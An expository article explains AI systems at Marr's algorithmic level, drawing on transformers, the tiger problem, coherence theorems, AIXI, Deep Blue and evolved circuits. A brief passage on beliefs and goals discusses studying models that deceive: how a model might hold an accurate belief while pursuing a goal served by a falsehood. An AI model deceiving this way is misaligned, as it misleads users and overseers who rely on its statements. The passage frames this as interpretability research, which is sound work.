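# Understanding AI at the algorithmic level: how beliefs, goals and updates are stored and changed

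## What it means to understand an AI at the algorithmic level

Understanding an AI system at the algorithmic level means knowing its parts, what the signals between them represent, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The phrase comes from the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of any information-processing system, brain or machine, has to cover three levels. Cognitive scientists widely adopted his framework, and Hamrick and Mohamed applied it to machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020).

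The scheme is relevant to AI because engineers write only a small part of a modern system. They choose a neural network's overall structure and a score for it to improve, and an automatic procedure then sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A person can have all those numbers and still be unable to explain how the system reaches an answer.

### Marr's three levels

Marr's first level, the computational level, covers what a system computes and why. The second, the algorithmic level, covers the representations it uses and the steps it performs on them. The third, the implementation level, covers the physical medium in which those steps happen.

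Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that an explanation at this level must also cover why the system needs that function and no other, which means looking outside the machine at the task. A register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what people expect of a bill: an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price.

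None of this explains how the register adds. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) restates the example with a choice of decimal, binary or Roman numerals. In decimal, a register adding 37 and 25 first adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to reach 62. In binary, the same sum is 100101 plus 011001, which equals 111110. The numeral system is a format, a rule for what each signal stands for, and the procedure depends on it. At the implementation level, either procedure could run on toothed wheels or on silicon.

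A customer cannot tell the two registers apart while both work. If the carrying mechanism breaks in each, the decimal register gives 52 for the same sum and the binary one gives 60. Someone who knew the algorithm each register uses could have predicted both errors without opening the case, but knowing only that the machines add would not have been enough.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) states the distinction more formally. If a system's behaviour is a function *f* from input states to output states, the algorithmic level describes how the system gets from input to output, through intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ and the transitions between them. The implementation level describes where those states and transitions are located in the system's physical components.

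### Networks, transformers and one step of training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. Each unit adds up the signals reaching it, after multiplying each by the weight of its link, and a fixed function converts the total into the unit's own signal:

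$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the signal from unit *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from *i* to *j*, $b_j$ is a constant for unit *j*, and $\phi$ is the fixed function. The signals are called activations, and the network recomputes them for every input. Training sets the weights and constants, together called parameters, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. Large networks have billions of parameters, sometimes trillions.

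Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network from 2017. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how a transformer processes text. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The software replaces each token with a number and then with a vector, a long list of numbers learned during training. A stack of layers then processes these vectors.

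Attention layers move information between positions in the text. For each position, the layer scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector might at first carry features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the same architecture in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

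Training compares those probabilities with real text. The loss, a measure of error, is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then changes all the weights at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the full list of weights and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a single weight *w* = 1 outputs 2 for the input 2. If the right answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Training a language model repeats this kind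 of step over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly.

The formula moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It contains no term for a belief, a goal or a plan, so any organisation the network develops is a by-product.

### Why the numbers are not enough

Language models develop capabilities that researchers fail to predict from the training objective, the training data and the architecture. This happens even though engineers know the logic gates in the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and wrote the training objective themselves. Keller and Eisenmann observe that this knowledge makes a language model look, at first, like a system that people already understand at every level.

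*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws a comparison with a car's differential. This mechanism lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner while a single shaft drives both. Quantum field physics determines, in principle, everything the differential will do. But someone who asked how it works and heard about quantum fields would still not know, because the answer lies in how the gears mesh. Weights, activations and gradient descent likewise describe a network completely, but at too low a level to explain how it works.

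Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reach the same conclusion starting from Marr's levels. They argue that without further interpretation, these levels apply only trivially to a trained network, with its vectors as the representations and the whole computation from input to output as the algorithm. That is like explaining the cash register by saying that it represents prices as voltages and that its algorithm is whatever the circuit does.

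The training objective does explain some behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Researchers had predicted this kind of failure from the objective alone. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and 30 presumably appears more often than 29. As with the broken registers, the error is also evidence about the algorithm. A procedure that counted the letters one at a time would have no special trouble with 29, so GPT-4 was probably not using one, though the scores do not show what it did instead.

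*If Anyone Builds It* gives Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example of a system that meets the full standard. Deep Blue's builders could have stated what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its play.

### At which level interpretability works

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such knowledge from networks after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes its aim as finding a "succinct algorithmic process" that explains a model's decisions on a task, but adds that the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation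 valid. Davies and Khakzar divide the work into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. These descriptions place the field at Marr's second level.

Other writers place interpretability at the third level, implementation. Ku et al. assign most of the field's tools to this level, including activation patching, which replaces some activations to see how the output changes, and the tracing of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform one computation. They reserve the algorithmic level for behavioural experiments, such as studies of systematic errors. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, also hold that interpretability "shines at the implementation level", but they expect it to meet behavioural work at the algorithmic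 level. He et al. judge that much of the research up to 2024 was about implementation and that some had begun to address the algorithmic level.

Some of this disagreement is about what "implementation" means. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* allows an implementation to be physical or in software. If a network's implementation is the chip it runs on, its units and circuits are part of the algorithm. If the implementation is the units and weights, circuits carry out the algorithm rather than belonging to it. Ku and colleagues concede that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks.

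One of Holtzman and Tan's own examples is hard to assign to a single level. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and found that the networks did it by rotating around a circle. Holtzman and Tan count this as a success at the implementation level, but the result includes a format (positions on a circle) and a procedure (rotation), just as "decimal digits, with carrying" does for the cash register. The level a finding is assigned to seems to matter less than whether it describes both the format and the steps, and whether the network really uses them.

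### Beliefs, goals and updates

A belief here is an internal state that represents how things are or might be, and that the system uses to produce its outputs. The most explicit form is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over possible states of the world given what the system has observed. A goal is a state or rule that ranks outcomes and steers the outputs towards the higher-ranked ones. Its most explicit form is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. An update is a change to a belief or a goal. A system doesn't need to be conscious to meet these definitions.

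For each belief or goal, we can ask where the system stores it, in what format, and what changes it. Suppose one memory cell in a digital thermostat holds the measured temperature as 195 and another holds the temperature the user has set as 210, both in tenths of a degree. The format is the same, so someone reading the memory could not tell the belief from the goal by looking at the numbers. They differ in how the device uses them and in what changes them. The sensor overwrites the measured temperature every few seconds, while only the buttons change the set temperature.

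All of these questions are open for a trained network. A belief might be stored in the weights, in the activations, or partly in both, and nobody chose its format. Griffiths and colleagues formalize two ways of updating a network on a set of examples *D*. Further training can replace the weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, so that the network computes $f_{\theta'}(x)$ instead of $f_{\theta}(x)$. With in-context learning, a user puts the examples in the text given to the model, which then computes $f_{\theta}(x, D)$ without changing its weights.

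Asking a model what it believes is an unreliable way to learn what it stores. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked directly whether women are poor at management, gave a cautious answer that warned against stereotypes. When asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired "home", "parent" and "wedding" with Julia and "office", "management" and "salary" with Ben. Both results are behaviour, so they show that two ways of asking can disagree but don't establish what the network stores.

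Distinguishing beliefs from goals matters when studying deception, because a model may make a false statement either because it has a false belief or because it has an accurate belief and a goal that the falsehood serves. These two problems need different fixes. The algorithmic questions that He and colleagues list about a deceptive model include how it represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its output.

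### The understandability and effability principles

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have proposed two design principles based on the value of such knowledge. The broader one, set out in *Understandability Principle*, is that the more designers understand of what goes on inside an AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. Hardly anyone objects, and *Understandability Principle* says the idea is close to an applause light, a statement that wins approval without committing anyone to much. The only opponents it identifies are people who doubt that alignment needs deliberate design at all.

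The effability principle is narrower and, according to the same page, more controversial. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Effability principle*, proposes that the chance of success rises with insight into the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations. Knowing what one part does would satisfy the first principle, but the second requires knowing how the parts fit together, because that determines which of them can stay fixed while others change. Yudkowsky's example is the distinction between beliefs and preferences in expected utility. A designer who understands this distinction can aim for a stable goal and let only the beliefs change. An agent that finds the cheese out of reach, for example, revises its beliefs about how to get cheese but still wants it. Without the idea of expected utility, a designer may suppose that every goal has to be open to change if the AI is to adapt to a changing world.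 Yudkowsky also imagines someone running a large reinforcement learner (a system trained by reward) without knowing where it keeps its preferences or what they are. He allows that this person might succeed with enough monitoring and caution, but he would not recommend trying it.

He presents the principle as a hope and supports it with one historical example and an argument from that example. He also names its chief rival, the supervisability principle. According to this principle, behaviour is the only thing about an AI that people can train by direct comparison with something they know to be aligned, namely human behaviour, so designers should focus on making the AI's behaviour match human behaviour as faithfully as possible. Supporters of both principles want to understand certain facts about the AI as well as they can, but they disagree about which facts a designer should make clearest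 first.

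## An agent whose beliefs, goals and updates are all specified

Some agents are fully understood because their designers wrote down every belief, goal and update rule in advance. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes one small enough to work through by hand.

### The tiger problem

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind a random door.

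Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which uses the belief state to choose an action. The belief state assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Here it reduces to one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the estimator passed on only the most likely state, the policy would receive the same input whether the agent was 51 or 99 per cent sure, so it could not keep listening in the first case and stop in the second.

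The estimator works by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *b* is the current probability that the tiger is on the left, then after a sound from the left the new probability is

$$b' = \frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b)}$$

The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One sound from the left raises this to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5. The agent doesn't need to remember the individual sounds, because the current probability contains all the information they provided about the tiger's location.

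Listening leaves the tiger where it is. When an action can change the world, the estimator also has to allow for the action's likely effects:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing *o* once the world is in *s′*. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with an agent in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. The other three look alike, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal,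 they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

The tiger agent's payoffs define its goal. If *p* is the probability that a door is safe, the expected reward for opening it is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). A simplified version of the best policy is to listen until the expected reward for opening one of the doors is positive, then open that door.

| Agreeing sounds | Probability that the other door is safe | Expected reward, tiger costs 100 | Expected reward, tiger costs 20 |
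|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −5 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 | +5.5 |
| Two | about 0.97 | about +6.7 | about +9.1 |

With the original payoffs, the agent listens at least twice. If the designer cuts the penalty for opening the tiger's door to 20, the agent opens a door after one sound. Its belief after that sound is still 0.85, and the rule that produced the belief is unchanged. The designer has changed one number in the goal and could have worked out the effect in advance. If the designer fitted a worse microphone instead, they would change the 0.85 in the estimator and leave the payoffs alone.

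An observer who saw only that the agent opened a door sooner could not tell whether it assigned a smaller penalty to the tiger or trusted its hearing more. With the original payoffs, an agent that considered its hearing 95 per cent accurate would also open a door after one sound. Someone who could read the two stores could distinguish these explanations.

The simple policy ignores the value of further listening. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent that faces the problem repeatedly, and found that it should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The simple policy happens to do the same. But if listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the best policy waits for a lead of five sounds, while the simple one opens a door at a lead of four.

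### The same behaviour without a stored belief

The agent can also follow the best policy without ever computing a probability. It can use what Kaelbling and colleagues call a plan graph, in which each node specifies an action and each possible sound leads to another node. The agent only has to keep track of its current node, which amounts to counting how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. When the difference reaches two, it opens the door where it has heard the tiger less often.

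From the usual starting point, this agent makes the same choices as one that computes the probabilities and follows the best policy, but it doesn't store the numbers 0.85, 10 or −100. The accuracy of listening and the penalty for the tiger were both used to calculate the graph, which retains only the threshold of two. To make the agent less averse to the tiger, a designer would have to work out a new graph, because there is no stored penalty to edit. Separate storage of belief and goal is therefore a property of one algorithm for the task, and an agent can perform well without it.

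### Probabilities, utilities and coherence

Much of the support for the effability principle comes from the kind of separation found in the first tiger agent. In Yudkowsky's chess example, designers can give a program a fixed, known preference for winning and improve only its beliefs, letting it refine its probabilities about which policies win until they are more accurate than any human's. Yudkowsky also notes that scientific curiosity is a useful strategy for an agent that only wants to make paperclips, so an apparently new interest need not be a new goal.

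This is an argument for building agents with separate probabilities and utilities. It doesn't show that an AI will have them if nobody builds them in. To argue that it will, Yudkowsky relies on coherence theorems. By his rough summary, an agent that avoids dominated strategies can be viewed as choosing according to consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. A strategy is dominated when another is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

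His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. The diner lost the penny because these preferences are inconsistent, meaning that no assignment of scores to the three toppings fits them.

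The essay also describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives for a tenth of the money. Apart from complications with purchases too large for the budget, he can avoid such mistakes only if his choices are consistent with some constant price per life, whether or not he has that price in mind.

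Yudkowsky concludes from arguments like these that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function even if its designers never write one, and that "you just won't know where it is". He thinks it is wiser to write one deliberately and know what it contains.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no one has proved a theorem that supports this conclusion. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how inconsistent probabilities can lead an agent into bets that are sure to lose, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any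 two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Thornley argues against taking completeness for granted. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences. The usual argument against such gaps is that the person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar worse off. Thornley replies that their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. They can avoid the loss by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Given some assumptions, including that the agent knows in advance what trades are coming, this policy never requires it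 to act against its preferences.

If Thornley is right, an advanced agent could avoid every dominated strategy of this kind without being an expected utility maximiser. He does not show that real AIs will have preferential gaps. His objection also does not refute the design argument, because an engineer can still write a utility function into an agent.

Another difficulty is that coherence alone rules out very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, since a function can rate that exact history above all others. An agent that twitches at random is coherent in this sense, though hardly anyone would say it had a goal.

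A valid theorem also wouldn't show where an agent stores its utilities. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that the hospital example proves nothing about a number in the administrator's head. If the administrator accepts every option under $500,000 per life and rejects every option over $600,000, and nothing in between comes up, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The plan graph is an even clearer case because its choices in the tiger problem are fully coherent, yet it contains no utility function. A trained network may also have no separate store of utilities to find.

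### Deep Blue's meaning and Deep Blue's moves

The tiger agent has two states and three actions, so it is little evidence of whether a highly capable system can be equally easy to read. Deep Blue is the usual evidence that one can. If Anyone Builds It claims that Deep Blue's builders knew what every number in it meant, both the numbers they put in and those that arose while the program ran. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's account, not the engineers' own. They argue that nobody building a machine by hand would add a gear without knowing what it did.

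Yet the same engineers could not have said where Deep Blue would move next. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this to prediction "without machine aid". An engineer with a second copy of the program could find its next move by running it.

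The engineers knew how Deep Blue chose among moves and that it chose them to win, so they could be more confident about the result of a game than about any move in it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast for any single turn is therefore the same for both programs. But a move that the observer thought unlikely is probably bad if RandomBlue makes it, so the observer should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes it, the observer should expect to do worse, because the program has probably found something that the observer missed.

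To test whether someone understands a system's algorithm, it is therefore better to ask them what would happen if a part changed than to ask them to predict the system's next output. The designer of the tiger agent, for example, can say what would happen if the penalty fell from 100 to 20.

### AIXI, a full definition without an algorithm

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has a complete mathematical definition and no usable procedure. It extends the tiger agent's method from two possible states to every environment that a computer program could generate. As *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes it, the agent gives each environment a prior probability, which is its weight before any evidence comes in, and combines them all into one mixture:

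$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is one possible environment, $w_\nu$ is its prior probability, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of all environments considered. As observations arrive, environments that predicted them badly lose weight, by the same rule the tiger agent uses. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the weighted environments. Its belief is the weighted set of environments, its goal is the sum of future rewards, and its update is Bayes' rule.

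In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but also "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". This is because AIXI is only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to know when they have settled. In Marr's terms, AIXI is fully described at the computational level but has no runnable description at the algorithmic level.

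The definition also leaves open the choice of AIXI's starting beliefs, or prior, which can decide how it behaves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a result by Leike and Hutter about what they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI strongly believes that if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy, it will receive zero reward from then on. It may then never depart from the policy, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the belief. The starting belief alone causes this failure, since the goal and update rule are the same as in any other version of AIXI. One remedy is to make the agent explore, for example by having it draw an environment at random according to its current beliefs and act for a time as though that environment were the true one.

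AIXI is guaranteed to be optimal only in the weak sense that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that many agents would still outperform AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about the planet. For example, Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI, though it would do worse at tasks unrelated to driving.

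### A readable learning rule with unreadable contents

Deep Blue and the tiger agent both used concepts supplied by their designers. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world must form some concepts of its own, which can make a hand-written design much less clear. Suppose engineers write a learning rule, understand every line of it, and then give the agent a library to read. They still know how the agent learns, but what it has learned was never in their code and may be as hard to interpret as the weights of a trained network.

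Designers could build a larger version of the tiger agent without telling it about doors or tigers, using a rule that creates whatever states best predict its sensor readings. After a year, the agent might have 40,000 states, each identified only by a number. The estimator still applies Bayes' rule, and its probabilities still sum to one. But nobody knows what state 17,203 stands for, so the designers can't tell what the agent believes when it assigns that state a probability of 0.85.

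The designers want to attach a penalty of 100 to meeting a tiger, but they cannot tell which of the 40,000 states contain tigers. So although the agent stores its utilities separately, as Yudkowsky recommends, nobody knows how to set them. Separating beliefs from goals helps a designer only if the goal can refer to things in the world through beliefs that the designer can read.

A model of the world can be very large and still be readable. Video game engines and epidemic simulators contain models too large for any one person to hold in mind, but their builders can read them because people wrote and labelled the parts. Designers might also be able to take a middle course between writing everything by hand and leaving everything to training, by writing a learning rule that forces whatever the agent learns into a form they can inspect. It is much less clear that this could work for a system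 that had to learn most of what people know. Such a system would learn concepts that nobody had anticipated or prepared labels for, and someone would have to work out afterwards what those concepts were.

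## From designed systems to evolved ones

People write some AI systems line by line, while an automatic procedure produces others almost entirely. In most systems, designers fix some parts and let data or a search settle the rest. The table compares five kinds of system by who or what fixed the structure, the objective and the contents (the particular numbers or connections that determine how the system behaves).

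| System | Structure | Objective | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program, such as Deep Blue | Programmers | Programmers | Programmers |
| Bayesian network with learned numbers | Experts, who choose the variables and links | Designers, who choose a measure of fit to the data | Data |
| AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Engineers, who wrote the search and laid out a network | The rules of the game | Training on games against itself |
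| Language model trained end to end | Engineers, who choose the layers | Engineers, who choose the loss | Training on text |
| Circuit from evolutionary search | The search, within the limits of the chip | Engineers, who choose a score | The search |

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables directly influence others. A doctor might draw an arrow from "flu" to "fever", then use hospital records to estimate how often patients with flu have a fever, say 90 per cent. The doctor decided what that number would represent before calculating it. A language model's weights are also learned from data, but without anyone deciding what each one will represent.

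AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a search procedure that engineers wrote with a neural network that learned from games. For a position *s*, the network gives each move *a* a probability $P(s,a)$ and estimates the result of the game. The search uses these numbers to decide which line of play to examine next. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

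Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimated result of the lines already examined through that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those lines, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from the position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has examined 16 lines. Fifteen went through a move with an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, which scores 0.65. One went through a move with an average of 0.3 and a probability of 0.4, which scores 1.1, so the search tries that one next. Training later adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search examined most, and its estimates towards the actual results.

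An engineer can say what every number in this formula means, and that raising *c* would make the search try neglected moves more often. But the engineer can't tell from the code why the network rates a position at 0.3. AlphaZero's search is therefore easier to understand than its network.

The five systems can still be ordered roughly by how much people specified. The objective hardly affects the order, because people chose it for all five. But for a trained or evolved system, the objective is a score used to make the system, and the finished system doesn't necessarily contain or pursue that score.

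Evolved systems may seem bound to be harder to understand than designed ones. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a similar common view, that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. On this view, logic-based systems are usually clearer than statistical ones because each statement in them has an exact meaning, and engineers can sometimes prove that such a system meets its specification. Bayesian networks are clearer than neural networks, and complex products of evolutionary algorithms are usually opaque. Anyone who accepts this view might want to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones clearer.

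MIRI then questions the ordering. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 rules or nodes, it is less obvious which is clearer. A user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something. But if its nodes match no human concepts, like the tiger agent's 40,000 states, which were identified only by number, the network may be no more transparent than a large neural network. MIRI also asks how much of a system's apparent transparency comes from the software used to inspect it.

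### Flint's argument about search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives a reason to expect that anything found by search will be hard to understand. Flint uses "search" to mean setting up an automatic procedure that tests many candidates against a score, which covers both evolution and gradient descent. He uses "design" to mean building something from materials the builder understands.

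In Flint's account, a designer alternates between construction and factorization. Construction means putting existing pieces together until something works, which teaches the designer how the pieces behave. Factorization means reorganising the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. For example, a programmer might move a long stretch of code for minimising a function into its own unit, with a note saying that it takes a function and a starting point and returns a nearby minimum. The programmer then only needs to remember the note. Flint defines a whole system as comprehensible if its parts are comprehensible and joining them takes only a limited amount of further construction.

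Search only makes a candidate, scores it and makes another. Gradient descent scores a network by calculating the loss and its gradient, then makes the next candidate by changing the weights. The score measures performance, so a network gains no advantage from having parts that are simple to describe.

Flint adds that the vast majority of candidates are unwieldy. Someone who went through every valid Python program would find an enormous amount of tangled code before reaching a program that a software company would accept. Well-organised neural networks are presumably also a tiny fraction of all networks, and a search that started from one would probably move away from it at the next step. Flint concludes that search produces unwieldy things by default, and that people can judge them only by testing them from the outside.

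Flint illustrates the drawback with a program that sorts whole numbers, where one wrong answer would kill. A person could write a program that goes through the list and inserts each number in its place among those already sorted. A list of one number is in order, and each insertion keeps the sorted part in order, so the method works for a list of any length. They could instead train a neural network on unlimited examples until it passed every test. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee correct answers for lists longer than the longest one tested, or for numbers larger than the largest. To trust the network, Flint says, he would have to take it apart, write down what each piece did, and check whether the pieces made up a correct sorting procedure.

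The computer scientist Danny Hillis used search to produce a sorting program. *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), an essay by the venture investor Steve Jurvetson in MIT Technology Review, describes the evolved code as good at sorting but inscrutable.

Flint's claim about the vast majority of candidates gives his argument less support than it seems to, because a search doesn't draw programs at random. Most Python programs don't sort numbers, yet a search can find one that does. Whether a search finds a readable candidate depends on how common such candidates are among those that score well and that it can reach. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint reviews, thinks good readable models usually exist. She argues that a finite set of data can't single out one best model, so many models will do almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be readable. One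 of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts arrests from age, sex and past offences. That problem has a few inputs that people already understand, and it is much less clear that a model simple enough to read could predict text well.

Even if readable models exist, a search has to favour them to find them, and it is easy to favour the wrong thing. Flint describes an attempt by Wu and colleagues, who trained networks for medical diagnosis and added a reward to the training score if a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, could imitate a network's outputs. On one task the network and its tree agreed in 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. Flint objects that the reward affected only the outputs, so the tree doesn't describe how the network works and is no help when the two disagree.

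### A circuit that used the chip itself

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an extreme product of search. Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm configure a real chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits of settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it no clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than its cells' reaction times.

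The algorithm started with 50 random strings of settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the string by comparing the average output for the two frequencies. Strings with higher scores had more offspring, and mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits in each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no errors that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

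To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick cells at random, fix their outputs at a constant value, and undo the change if performance fell. He also had to check some cells by eye, because their effects were too small for the program to detect. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one such cell's output constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

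The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across a range of about 10°C, but outside that range its output began to flicker. When Thompson loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to explain the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They redrew it as three groups of logic gates and examined what happened when the input went high for a time and then low again. While the input was high, they detected no activity in the gates after the first few tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output correctly indicated whether the pulse had been long or short. The effect did not appear in a simulation or in a copy made from separate chips.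 Thompson and Layzell guessed that a slow change of charge somewhere in the silicon recorded the length of the pulse, but couldn't confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell did work out the other steps. When a pulse ends, the first group of gates starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two groups turn the start of that oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside these signals' paths and alter their timing. Thompson and Layzell also showed that the gates return to the same state whenever the input goes high, so the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after running normally for a long time. An engineer could rely on that result without knowing how the circuit stores the pulse's length.

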